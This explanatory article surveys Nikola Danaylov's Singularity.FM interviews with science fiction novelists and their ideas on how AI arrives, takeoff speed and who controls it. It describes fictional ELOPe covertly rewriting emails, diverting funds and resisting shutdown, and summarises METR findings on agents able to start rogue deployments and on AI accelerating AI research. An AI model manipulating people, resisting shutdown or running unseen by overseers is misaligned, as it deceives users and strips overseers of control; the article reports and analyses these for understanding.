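# Nikola Danaylov's Singularity.FM interviews with science fiction writers on the future of AI

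## The podcast, its host and the novelists he interviewed

Singularity.FM is an interview podcast about artificial intelligence and the human future, which Nikola Danaylov runs from Toronto. Most of his guests are scientists, philosophers and entrepreneurs, but since 2011 he has also interviewed science fiction novelists, some of them several times. Vernor Vinge, who named the technological singularity, appeared in April of that year. Charlie Stross, Karl Schroeder, Cory Doctorow, David Brin, Ramez Naam, William Hertling and Greg Bear followed. Most of these interviews took place before the end of 2015, years before ChatGPT, when the machines they discussed existed mainly in laboratories and the novelists' own books.

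Danaylov grew up in communist Bulgaria and served in its armed forces. He then studied drone warfare in North America, which led him to the singularity, according to the show notes of *Conversations with the Future with Nikola Danaylov*, an episode of the Future Grind podcast on which he was the guest. The biography on his website, Singularity Weblog, lists a first degree in political science, philosophy and economics from the University of Toronto and a master's in political science from York University, with a thesis on security where human and machine intelligence meet. Danaylov wrote in *Charlie Stross* (2011) that Stross's novel *Accelerando* was "at least in part responsible" for the blog and the podcast.

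In 2011 Danaylov won a place at Singularity University, a training organisation founded by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. It was based at NASA's Ames Research Center in California at the time. He later criticised it, writing that it "isn't about the singularity and isn't a university". On air he goes by Socrates, a name he says he did not deliberately choose. The name suits his stated aim of asking questions until people "give birth to their own ideas". He sometimes debates his guests as well, and he called his second interview with the economist Robin Hanson the most vigorous debate the show had ever had.

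Danaylov's biography dates his interviews from 2009, but that may be when the website began, since the first podcast episode on Singularity Weblog, a conversation with James Harvey, seems to be from 2010. The show's early name was Singularity 1 on 1. Danaylov still used that name in September 2016, in *Deconstructing Socrates and the Future of Singularity 1on1*, but by May 2018 Future Grind was introducing him as the host of Singularity.FM. Podstatus' *Singularity.FM*, a page of data from the podcast's feed, gives a total of 326 episodes, the latest from 29 November 2025. Danaylov claims listeners in over 100 countries, but his biography gives no download total, so the size of the audience is unclear. He takes no advertising or sponsorship and has paid for the work partly through donations and crowdfunding.

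### The vocabulary

The *technological singularity* is a supposed point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible for people today to foresee. Vinge set out the idea in a 1993 paper for NASA. According to the blog Centauri Dreams, he said in a later talk that he expected technology to let humans "create (or become) creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". The words "or become" allow for altered people as well as machines. Naam explores that possibility in his *Nexus* novels, about a technology that links human minds.

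A *superintelligence* is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. A chess program does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable one. Canavan (2008), in *The Rapture of the Nerds*, quotes a Guardian interview with Stross that describes a hardware version of the loop, in which an AI designs more powerful computers, these run a more powerful AI, and that AI designs the next computers even faster. Better software could drive the same loop. The Guardian's writer then defines the singularity as the point where change comes so quickly that it permanently alters human existence, which is slightly different from a future nobody can foresee. Danaylov once collected 17 definitions of the word, so two guests who both reject "the singularity" may be rejecting different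 things.

Writers on the subject also argue about how fast AI would go from human level to superintelligence. In a *hard takeoff* this takes hours to months, and in a *soft takeoff* it takes years to decades. According to *Future Technology*, an account of a talk by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, people who hope to merge with their machines are assuming a soft takeoff, because only then does AI improve slowly enough for humans to remain in charge.

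*Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits, for instance to live much longer. Neither this view nor the expectation of a singularity requires the other. Danaylov wrote a "Transhumanist Manifesto" and said fifteen years later that his perspective had changed.

### Long conversations with one guest

In 2016 Danaylov described his format as "anti-TED", a reference to the conference series known for short, polished talks. His interviews with novelists mostly run from 45 to 90 minutes. If his topic lists follow the order of the talk, he starts with the guest's life, moves on to the books and comes to the singularity late. In *Vernor Vinge* (2011), Danaylov began with Vinge's childhood and early interest in science fiction, then asked about the definition of the singularity, the 1993 paper, milestones on the way to the singularity and the chances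 of surviving it. He also asked Stross about survival, after discussing Stross's job as a programmer in the first dot-com boom and the short story that grew into *Accelerando*. He asked Hertling the same question in *William Hertling* (2015).

Repeating the question makes the writers easier to compare. The question is also loaded, since asking about the chances of survival half assumes that there will be something to survive. Not every guest accepted that assumption. Danaylov reported in *Karl Schroeder* (2012) that Schroeder thought the singularity possible but not probable.

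Danaylov came across Robert J. Sawyer through posters on the Toronto subway, read three of his novels in a row and then, as he tells it in *Robert J. Sawyer* (2011), "just had to interview" him. He had never heard of Schroeder until a reader suggested him by email, about a week before that interview went up. He tried for more than two years to interview Doctorow. Danaylov mostly talks to writers he admires, and the conversations go deeper into their books than a news interview would. But because he did not choose his guests for balance, the interviews are a poor guide to what science fiction writers in general believed.

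The best examples of the format are from a single day in November 2013, when Danaylov filmed four episodes at Greg Bear's house near Seattle: separate interviews with Naam, Hertling and Bear, and a discussion among all three. He had already interviewed Naam twice, in what he called low-tech fashion, but this time he had a producer and a cameraman.

Danaylov's hour-long interview with Naam covered the purpose of science fiction, whole brain simulation, the likelihood of war between humans and post-humans, and technological unemployment, according to the topic list in *Science Fiction Author Ramez Naam* (2014). *William Hertling* (Danaylov, 2014) lists the topics of a 45-minute interview, including the outlining of Hertling's first novel on the proverbial paper napkin, the use of hardware and software trends to predict progress, hard and soft takeoff, and whether the singularity was more likely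 to start in a hacker's garage or a military laboratory. The 90-minute interview with Bear strayed furthest from AI, with religion, photography and the birth of Comic-Con among the topics Danaylov noted in *SciFi Master Greg Bear* (2014).

In their half-hour joint discussion, the three novelists talked about what the singularity is, whether it could happen, conflict between humans and AI, the difference between thinking and computation, and whether belief in the singularity is a religion. The discussion was nearly not released, and in *Greg Bear, Ramez Naam and William Hertling on the Singularity*, Danaylov (2014) thanks a colleague whose new audio mix "basically saved the footage". He posted Naam's interview in January 2014, Hertling's in March, Bear's in late September and the discussion on 2 October, almost eleven months after the recording. The discussion is not a response to Nick Bostrom's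 *Superintelligence*, the book that brought the risks of AI to a wide public, because it was recorded before the book came out in the summer of 2014.

### Who came on, and when

The table gives the date Danaylov posted each interview. Exact dates come from his episode pages, the notes he publishes with each interview. Dates with an asterisk are estimates based on neighbouring posts in Singularity Weblog's list, which runs from newest to oldest but doesn't show dates.

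| Novelist | Posted | Book or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | 16 April 2011 | the singularity; *The Children of the Sky* then forthcoming |
| Charlie Stross | 1 June 2011 | *Accelerando*, *Rule 34* |
| Robert J. Sawyer | 9 November 2011; early 2016* | the *WWW* trilogy; *Quantum Night* |
| Ramez Naam | early 2012*; 5 January 2013; 20 January 2014; 3 July 2015 | *More Than Human*; *Nexus*; *Nexus* and *Crux*; *Apex* |
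| Karl Schroeder | 11 May 2012; 2020 (twice)* | *Lady of Mazes*, *Sun of Suns*; *Stealing Worlds*; the pandemic |
| Daniel H. Wilson | 15 June 2012 | *Robopocalypse*, *Amped* |
| Cory Doctorow | 11 September 2012; about 2019* | *The Rapture of the Nerds*; *Walkaway*, *Radicalized* |
| David Brin | 29 November 2012 | *Existence* |
| William Hertling | 7 March 2014; 16 March 2015 | *Avogadro Corp* and its sequels; *The Turing Exception* |
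| Hannu Rajaniemi | 31 August 2014 | the *Quantum Thief* trilogy |
| Greg Bear | 26 September 2014 | his career |
| Naam, Hertling and Bear | 2 October 2014 | joint discussion |
| Calum Chace | spring 2015* | *Pandora's Brain* |
| PJ Manney | spring 2015*; early 2018*; 2021 or 2022* | *(R)Evolution*; *(ID)entity*; *(CON)Science* |
| Ada Palmer | 2020 (twice)*; 2025 or 2026* | history and pandemics; *Terra Ignota*; *Inventing the Renaissance* |
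| Kim Stanley Robinson | late 2020 or early 2021* | *The Ministry for the Future* |

Eighteen of these 28 conversations took place between April 2011 and July 2015. *Ramez Naam on Apex, Science, Politics and Ethics* (Danaylov, 2015) is the last of the eighteen and Naam's final appearance. Vinge, Stross, Brin, Hertling and Bear do not return after it either. All six writers' interviews therefore predate the language models of the 2020s, and anything they got right or wrong about such systems was a prediction.

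The later interviews focus less on AI. Robinson talked about climate change, Palmer about history and the idea of progress, and Manney, in 2018, about companies that turn stories into weapons, such as Cambridge Analytica. When Schroeder returned in 2020, AI was still among the subjects, alongside pandemics and global warming. Danaylov's other guests in those years included critics of surveillance and scholars of unemployment, so the whole show had changed.

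Many of the novelists had technical training. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University for over thirty years. Brin holds a doctorate in physics. Wilson has one in robotics from Carnegie Mellon, as Danaylov mentions in *Daniel H. Wilson* (2012), and Rajaniemi has one in string theory, according to Danaylov's *Sci-Fi Author Hannu Rajaniemi on his Quantum Thief Trilogy* (2014). Naam spent 13 years at Microsoft, where he led teams working on search and machine learning. Their backgrounds are a reason to take their remarks on computing seriously, but much less reason to trust their forecasts about war or politics.

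### What survives of the interviews

The recordings are the best evidence of a guest's exact words and the question they answered. Most of the interviews exist as both audio and video, and the episode pages still link to the files. Danaylov's page for Wilson, for example, has an audio file to play or download. The pages have no transcripts, so checking a remark means finding it in an hour or more of talk.

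An episode page is much weaker evidence. It usually consists of a list of topics, a favourite quotation or two and a biography of the guest. The list for Hertling's first interview includes whether "an AI apocalypse is a plausible future scenario or not", which is good evidence that the two men discussed the question but doesn't show how Hertling answered it. The quotations are the guests' own words, but Danaylov picked the ones he liked and often cut them. The one from Naam that begins "The future isn't set in stone!" is missing part of the middle.

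He has also kept editing the pages for years. He last changed Vinge's page in July 2026 but left in a statement that Vinge lives in San Diego, although the site's list of posts refers to "the late Vernor Vinge". The date at the top of a page therefore may not apply to every sentence below it. In a written note in *David Brin* (2012), Danaylov corrects his on-air mistake of crediting the Oedipus tragedy to Aristophanes instead of Sophocles.

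Guests occasionally wrote about their interviews themselves. The day after his went up, Doctorow (2012) told readers of the blog Boing Boing, in *Interview with the Singularity Weblog*, that he had talked about *The Rapture of the Nerds*, the singularity and how fiction works. He linked to the interview under Danaylov's title, which calls the singularity a "progressive apocalypse". Doctorow's use of that title is modest evidence that the phrase is his own.

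Danaylov's book *Conversations with the Future* (2017) prints highlights of the interviews, including Vinge's. It is easier to quote than an audio file, but it covers only 21 visions, according to its subtitle, from a podcast with hundreds of guests. The highlights also omit most of the surrounding conversation, so the recordings remain the source for a novelist's full remarks.

The novels and essays are a separate body of evidence. A plot shows what its author could make believable, and a character may hold views that the author rejects. Sometimes, though, an author uses a character's words to explain his own idea. Schroeder's episode page includes his definition of a "technological maximum", a state in which everyone can work out the design of any machine, so nobody can build one that a rival cannot copy. He explains it by quoting a character from his novel *The Sunless Countries*, so in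 this case the character's words can count as Schroeder's own.

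## How the novelists expect machine intelligence to arrive

### An email tool with a goal

In Hertling's first novel, *Avogadro Corp* (2011), machine intelligence arrives by accident, through an office email tool. The Avogadro Corporation is a fictional internet company much like Google. David Ryan, one of its managers, leads development of ELOPe, the Email Language Optimization Program. ELOPe learns from past messages how people respond, and suggests wording that makes the recipient of a new email more likely to agree. It works well, but it uses so much computing power that an executive threatens to take its servers away.

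Ryan secretly gives ELOPe the goal of making its own project succeed, and lets it alter emails about the project without asking the senders. The altered emails are so persuasive that the project soon gets extra servers and programmers. With more computing power, ELOPe gets better at predicting people. It also works against anyone who might shut the project down, because a shutdown would defeat its goal. It redirects company money, reassigns staff and eventually arms itself, largely by sending messages that people take for ordinary instructions.

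Nobody in the novel sets out to build a mind. ELOPe protects itself because a cancelled project cannot succeed, so it needs no fear of death. Its move from choosing words to making plans is harder to accept, since a program that can pick a pleasing phrase does not necessarily understand budgets or know who controls the servers.

ELOPe's self-protection has since become less fanciful. In laboratory tests since 2025, some AI agents have acted against their operators to avoid being replaced, though the testers had usually designed the situation to provoke a conflict. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents that AI companies use internally and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that they "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. ELOPe fits this definition,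 though it is far more capable than the deployments METR had in mind.

### Hertling's forecast from computing trends

Danaylov's notes on the 2014 interview also list two subjects that bear on how AI might arrive: the falling cost of simulating a whole brain and the importance of theory of mind (the ability to model what others think). Danaylov writes that in 2015 the two men discussed the "democratization" of the hardware needed to run a general AI. Neither set of notes gives a date or a probability. Danaylov himself calls the scenarios in the novels plausible.

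Hertling published his figures between the filming and release of the first interview. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014), he suggested that the singularity might be "twenty or thirty" years off, which means between 2034 and 2044. He compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, where the answer depends on several probabilities that nobody knows well, and offered his numbers as one reasonable set.

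Hertling started with the minimum hardware that could run the first general AI and worked out how much the same program would need later. He supposed that it would need 10,000 computers at first. Under Moore's Law, as he used it, computing power doubles every 18 months, which is about a hundredfold in ten years and ten-thousandfold in twenty. The same AI would therefore need 100 computers after a decade and one after two. Alternatively, a single AI could still use 10,000 computers and by then run up to 10,000 times faster. Hertling expected a whole population of such minds within twenty years of the first, thinking faster than people and with different motives. He considered this a singularity even without an intelligence explosion.

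Hertling used chess as a precedent. Perhaps a few thousand people play at the highest level, but once a program could beat them, it could run on millions of ordinary computers. The comparison is good, and he may even have underestimated how soon an AI could be widely copied. Training a modern AI model takes an enormous cluster of chips, but running one copy takes only a small fraction of them, so its developer can run many copies as soon as training ends, without waiting for Moore's Law.

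However, the extrapolation predicts only how quickly an existing AI would become cheap, not when somebody will invent one. For the invention itself, Hertling relied on an analogy with aviation. People had built gliders for decades before engines made powered flight practical, and he thought AI might likewise be missing an enabling technology.

### Vinge's routes and Stross's doubts

Twenty years earlier, Vinge (1993) had described four routes to superhuman intelligence in *Technological Singularity*. People might build computers that are awake and smarter than humans. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. ELOPe is mostly an example of the first route, with a little of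 the second, since it acts through a company's employees. Naam's *Nexus* novels are examples of the third.

In the copy of the essay titled *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected rapid change afterwards, based on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. Humans can imagine the consequences of an action first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could run such simulations much faster than humans would speed up problem-solving again, and might create still more intelligent machines in less time than their own creation took.

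Danaylov's notes on the 2011 interview don't include the milestones Vinge named, though the interview's title, "We Can Surpass the Wildest Dreams of Optimism", suggests a hopeful tone. In a separate interview with Marshall, in *Time will tell*, Vinge divided the singularity into five trajectories, including AI, biomedical improvement and the use of computer interfaces to amplify human intelligence.

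Stross was more sceptical of any such scheme. Danaylov titled their interview "The World is Complicated. Elegant Narratives Explaining Everything Are Wrong!" The title is a warning against tidy forecasts in general, not a claim that a singularity is impossible.

Stross's novel *Accelerando* presents the darkest possibility, that a singularity might leave no room for humans. The machine descendants of human minds and automated companies take the inner planets apart to make more computing material, and the remaining humans have to move away. This doesn't require the machines to hate humans, only to have another use for the matter. This is the plot of a novel, though, and Danaylov's notes on the interview don't record how Stross rated humanity's chances.

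On another occasion, according to The Space Review, Stross feared "less that AI will enslave us" than that people would use it to take away our agency. He suggested that joint stock corporations may already behave somewhat like artificial intelligences, since their human parts are interchangeable and their aims can be hostile to human needs. Naam also compares corporations to superhuman minds, but he draws a reassuring conclusion.

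### What Naam and Hertling disagreed about

Hertling's essay was a reply to two guest posts that Naam wrote for Stross's blog in early 2014. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, calls Vinge's accelerating chain of ever smarter machines "almost certainly wrong". Hertling agreed that there would be no hard takeoff. They disagreed about whether general AI would arrive in the next few decades and how much a slower rise would matter.

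Naam believed that digital minds were possible, but he saw three obstacles to building them in software. Nobody knew how to do it. Companies had no reason to try, because a self-driving car would be worse if it had opinions of its own. And a sentient machine would put off investors and universities by raising ethical questions, such as whether switching it off is murder.

Hertling replied that evolution had produced minds without any theory, so the lack of one could not be an absolute obstacle. On incentives, he pointed to the billions of dollars already going into brain research and AI, and to elderly people who might want a companion. He had asked a conference audience who would like to be friends with Data, the android from *Star Trek*, and more than half had raised their hands. He acknowledged the ethical problems but said that similar concerns had not stopped people from building nuclear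 bombs.

Hertling was right about the incentives. Naam's argument conflated sentience with general ability, and companies now spend vast sums on general-purpose AI without settling whether it feels anything. But Naam also gave a fair description of what those companies sell. He expected "more software and hardware that understands what we want" and performs tasks for us, with only the appearance of an inner life.

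Naam's other route to a digital mind was to copy a human brain. An IBM simulation had modelled 1.6 billion neurons, about as many as a cat's brain has, at 1/600 of natural speed. A human brain has about 60 times as many neurons, so simulating one in real time would take roughly 37,000 times as much computing power. If computing improves a hundredfold every ten years, that would take a little over two decades. Naam put the date at 2035 to 2040, which Hertling seized on as a concession.

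Naam, however, thought computing power was the easy part. The only known way to map every connection in a brain was to cut it into extremely thin slices, which kills the person. The simulated neurons also lacked the receptors that drugs such as antidepressants act on, and the model left out the glial cells, which play a part in thinking. Early copies might well behave wrongly, and he was happy for someone else to be copied first.

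### The arithmetic of self-improvement

Naam bases his case against a hard takeoff on a small mathematical model from his second post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", which Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. In the model, intelligence means the ability to do AI research. The human team has an intelligence of 1 and can build an AI with an intelligence of 2. An AI twice as intelligent as another can do twice as much design work in one round.

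Everything then depends on how fast the work gets harder. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence *J* takes an amount of work proportional to *J*^*p*. If *p* is 1, a mind twice as intelligent takes twice the work, and if *p* is 2 it takes four times the work. Since the human team can just manage an AI of 2, an AI of intelligence *I* can build a successor of intelligence

*J* = 2 × *I*^(1/*p*)

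With *p* = 2, the first AI has an intelligence of 2 and builds a successor of 2 × √2, or 2.83, a gain of 41 per cent. That AI builds one of 3.36, a gain of 19 per cent. The next two gains are 9 and 4 per cent, and intelligence never passes 4, twice the first AI's level. These figures match those in Naam's updated essay.

Gwern's quotation shows that his original post gave a lower figure, with the AI able to design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The formula gives that figure without the 2 in front. This must be a mistake, because without the 2 the human team could never have built an AI smarter than itself.

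The table works the model through for several assumptions, with the human team at 1.

| How hard the next design is | 1st AI | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to intelligence (*p* = 1) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| Slightly steeper (*p* = 1.1) | 2 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 11.2 | 2,048 |
| Square (*p* = 2) | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| Exponential | 2 | 2.69 | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.15 |
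| Square, but computing resources double each round | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| Square, but each AI builds on the previous design | 2 | 3.16 | 4.41 | 5.72 | none |

The first four rows support Naam's claim that almost any difficulty that grows faster than linearly prevents a runaway. But the ceiling in the second row is about two thousand times the human team's level, which would not reassure anyone living through the rise.

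The result depends on the assumption that resources are fixed. Each AI in the first four rows has only its own intelligence to work with and never gets more computers than its predecessor had. Gwern objects to this assumption, and Naam himself noted that the model left out the gains from ordinary hardware progress. If resources double every round, square difficulty produces the same series as linear difficulty. Hertling's forecast of millions of cheap copies concerns the very resources that the model holds constant.

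The ceiling also depends on the assumption that every AI has to build its successor from scratch. In the last row, each AI only has to make the improvement, and the ceiling disappears. The gains still shrink, from 58% to 40% to 30%, so progress is steady rather than a takeoff.

Naam supported the steep curve with examples from chemistry, where exactly simulating more than a few electrons is hopeless even on computers trillions of times cheaper than those of the 1950s. Gwern answers that practical work rarely needs an exact solution. Programmers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Protein folding was another of Naam's examples, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since learned to predict the structures of many proteins without simulating all the physics. These examples don't show that designing intelligence is easy, but they do show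 that one cannot infer the value of *p* from the difficulty of exact chemistry.

Naam's other example is Intel. The company used tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. This loop sustained Moore's Law but did not speed it up. By the same reasoning, Naam thought the first smarter-than-human AI would be no match for all the people behind it, and might just get some "good job offers". The comparison is weak because Intel's engineers did not get smarter as its chips improved, whereas in an intelligence explosion the engineers improve too.

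Hertling had a different argument against a hard takeoff, which was that testing improvements would take an AI too long. Suppose an AI has 1,000 possible improvements to test, and each needs ten hours of training and two hours of tests. A single round would take 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. He argued that the AI could not test many ideas at once because it would already fill its 10,000 computers. But by his own forecast, the same machines could hold 100 copies ten years later, which would cut a round to five days.

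*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats both men's concerns as parts of one problem. It starts from a standard equation in which an AI's rate of improvement is proportional to its capability raised to a power *r*. Capability grows more slowly than exponentially if *r* is below 1, grows exponentially if *r* equals 1, and becomes infinite in a finite time if *r* is above 1. When each AI builds on the last, *r* equals 2 − *p*, so Naam's square law (*p* = 2) gives *r* = 0, which means capability rises at a constant rate.

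AI capability improves in rounds, and each round takes time. If the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In practice, the rounds cannot keep getting shorter forever, because training a model or making a chip always takes some time. If the rounds have a minimum length, capability cannot reach infinity by any date, however large the steps become. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, which would be enough for a hard takeoff.

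### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 adds

For a long time none of this had much data behind it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argued that philosophers who defended the idea relied on growth assumptions they had not adequately supported. Researchers have since begun to measure the feedback loop.

The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where METR staff spent eleven weeks. In their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The central figure on Anthropic's own capability index was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice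 as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from growing over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. The case for a continuing acceleration rests on the unreleased models.

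A single jump would not be unusual. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, and the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Those models brought a one-off gain and a trend two to three times as steep. An invention like this can speed up progress even if AI didn't design it, which is why METR's estimate of AI's own share matters so much.

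If that estimate is right, AI already helps to build better AI, and Naam underestimated how much this feedback loop would contribute so early. The diminishing returns he described still apply, though. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster the researchers must be working. Training compute did not grow any faster than before, so the whole gain must come from better methods arriving two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easiest ideas being found first, she estimated a speedup of about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

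Ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress, and AI's help must keep growing just to hold that pace, because good ideas become harder to find. Cotra nevertheless thinks that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In terms of Naam's model, the dispute is now over whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and one year of faster progress is consistent with either answer.

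The evidence favours Hertling on timing, since the loop was at work well before his earliest date of 2034. Vinge's window, which closes in 2030, also remains possible. The evidence does not yet show whether the takeoff will be hard or soft. Much of it concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to judgement, long-term planning or running a company, as ELOPe does in the novel.

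In an interview published as Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, Vinge said the singularity will be "very obvious" when it happens. The approach to it may be less obvious. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's latest test results and warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

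## Who controls the technology and what goes wrong

### A drug that links minds

Naam's novels *Nexus* (2012), *Crux* (2013) and *Apex* (2015) are about a drug made of tiny machines that settle in the brain. Users can run software on the machines and exchange thoughts and feelings with each other. The story takes place in 2040. The American government has banned the drug, but Kaden Lane, a young scientist who has improved it, wants everyone to be free to use it. By the start of *Crux*, his version, Nexus 5, has been out for six months.

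The results are mixed. In Thailand, a group of children born with Nexus in their brains live as a happy family. In the United States, the Post-Human Liberation Front uses the drug to turn people into living bombs aimed at the president and his allies. Lane wants to stop them, and only he has access to the back door he built into Nexus 5. Bounty hunters and the CIA are after him, and others want the back door for themselves. Lane gave the technology to everyone, but because he kept a back door, open access did not settle who controlled it.

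Naam's trilogy is mostly about human enhancement. Machine intelligence appears in one character, a scientist whose mind now runs on a computer in Shanghai. The Chinese authorities hold her captive, and her daughter Ling tries to free her. The scientist, who started out as a person, is the closest the books come to a superintelligence. This fits Naam's view that copying a brain was one of the few believable routes to a digital mind.

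Naam's trilogy features a drug that links living brains and a captive scientist whose brain is simulated on a computer, and the two rest on different science. In 2015 Danaylov asked Naam about sceptics such as the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, who denies that a digital computer can simulate a brain. If Nicolelis is right, the captive scientist is impossible, but the drug might still work.

### Fear, prohibition and a race

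Naam did not expect the real world to follow his novels. In *Talking Transhumanism With Novelist Ramez Naam* (April 2013), his best guess was that consumers would win. People want to live longer and be more capable, and he thought governments would give in to that demand. Regulators could approve drugs that cure disease but had no procedure for drugs that make healthy people smarter, and he expected them to create one.

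He said the "wild card" was "terrible things happening". The attacks of 11 September 2001 had reversed a long American trend towards greater civil liberties. If terrorists used biotechnology or neurotechnology in a major attack, society might recoil and governments might lock the technology down, which is what happens in the backstory of *Nexus*.

In the novels, prohibition then leads to surveillance. Police cannot easily detect a drug that is already inside someone's head, so they have to watch people closely to enforce the ban. A ban needs far more policing when millions of people want what it forbids, as Naam thought they would want enhancement. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning without watching their citizens for it, because hardly anyone wants to do it.

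*Ramez Naam on Nexus* (Danaylov, 2013) lists the subjects of the January 2013 interview, including "why fear is the path to Big Brother totalitarianism" and the "prisoner's dilemma and the militarization of science". The wording is Danaylov's, so although the first phrase sounds like a conclusion, it is weak evidence of what Naam said. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of how two parties can each choose sensibly and both end up worse off. In an invented example, two countries must each decide whether to keep brain-linking technology for medicine or make weapons from it. Higher scores are better, and country A's score comes first.

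| | B holds back | B builds weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds weapons** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores higher by building weapons, whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or builds them too (1 instead of 0). B can reason the same way, so both governments build weapons and score 1, even if neither wants a war. If both had held back, each would have scored 3.

Because countries face this choice every year, they have a way to avoid an arms race. Suppose each holds back until the other cheats and then builds weapons forever. A country that cheats scores 4 once and 1 every year after that, instead of 3 every year. Cheating brings no gain if each year counts for at least a third as much as the year before. But this works only if each country can see what the other is doing, and a ban that pushes research into secret laboratories makes that harder. A ban can therefore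 worsen the arms race as well as the surveillance.

Brin has been less worried about the military as a source of runaway AI. In an undated note on his website, in *DAVID BRIN's print interviews and discussions*, he quotes his own remark that soldiers "really love off-switches". That is a fair point about accidents, but it is less reassuring about an arms race, because the other side still has to match a weapon that has a reliable off-switch.

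Naam also worried that only the rich might be able to afford enhancement. If enhancements raise earnings, and higher earnings buy more enhancements, one layer of society could get further and further ahead of the rest. He thought a permanent overclass unlikely because prices usually fall, as they did for mobile phones. By 2013 there were about 5 billion mobile phones in the world, and poor farmers in India had smartphones. The comparison is good evidence about access but little evidence about control, because a farmer with a phone has no say over the network. In *Crux*, too, everyone has cheap access, but Lane still has a back door.

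### Terrans against Cosmists

In the same 2013 interview, Danaylov raised the possibility of a "global Giga War between Terrans and Cosmists". The terms come from Hugo de Garis, who used to direct an artificial brain laboratory at Xiamen University in China. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001) has a chapter on each camp. Cosmists want to build "artilects", or artificial intellects. In a conference paper also titled *The Artilect War*, de Garis put their potential at trillions of trillions of times the human level. Terrans oppose building them because they might wipe out humanity. A smaller camp, the Cyborgists, want to become artilects themselves.

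De Garis predicts that the Terrans will go to war against the other two camps in the second half of this century, and that billions of people may die, which he calls "gigadeath". Danaylov published a 90-minute interview with de Garis, *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012), about six months before the one with Naam. By the same logic as in the table above, the Terrans can no longer win once artilects exist, so they have a reason to strike early, and the Cosmists have a reason to prepare for an attack.

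Danaylov's notes show that "the likelihood of war between humans and post-humans" came up again in Seattle, but they don't include Naam's answer. In the quotation Danaylov chose from that interview, Naam says that the future depends "quite a lot on the choices that we make". That is hard to reconcile with an inevitable war, though it doesn't rule one out. The plot of *Crux*, in which the first attacks of such a war have already happened and Lane is trying to prevent the rest, is not a forecast.

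According to 33rd Square's *Ramez Naam Says Economics is Not Considered Enough* (2014), Naam would not call himself a transhumanist but thought that most people already live as transhumanists because they wear glasses, use smartphones and get new hips. If he is right, de Garis's camps have no clear border, and most people would belong partly to both.

De Garis told Vice that a grain of sand's worth of future computing matter could outperform a human brain about a billion times over, and that a baby with such a grain in its brain would no longer be human. An enhancement that large might create the border between human and nonhuman that glasses and hip replacements do not. But the change would probably still come in small steps, each of which many people would want, and it is hard to say at which step the Terrans would start to fight.

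### Licences and reputations in Hertling's later novels

Hertling's characters start trying to govern AI after a catastrophe. In *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012), Russian criminals force a teenager, Leon Tsarev, to write a computer virus. He designs it to evolve and absorb useful code from the machines it infects. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, the virus disables phones, vehicles and utilities almost overnight and later becomes self-aware.

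*The Last Firewall* (2013) is set in 2035. Tsarev now runs the Institute for Applied Ethics with Mike Williams, who helped create ELOPe, the email program in *Avogadro Corp*. The institute licenses and supervises every AI. The most powerful AIs, in Class IV, are a thousand times as intelligent as a human. Half of all people have no job, but a guaranteed income has ended poverty. Fourmilab notes that the institute's public support depends on this arrangement.

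AIs also rate one another. On his page for the next book, *The Turing Exception*, Hertling calls this a "rigid caste reputation system", in which only AIs that are trustworthy and contribute to human society gain power. The idea is clever because no human has to understand a Class IV mind to judge it, and each AI stays honest because it wants power.

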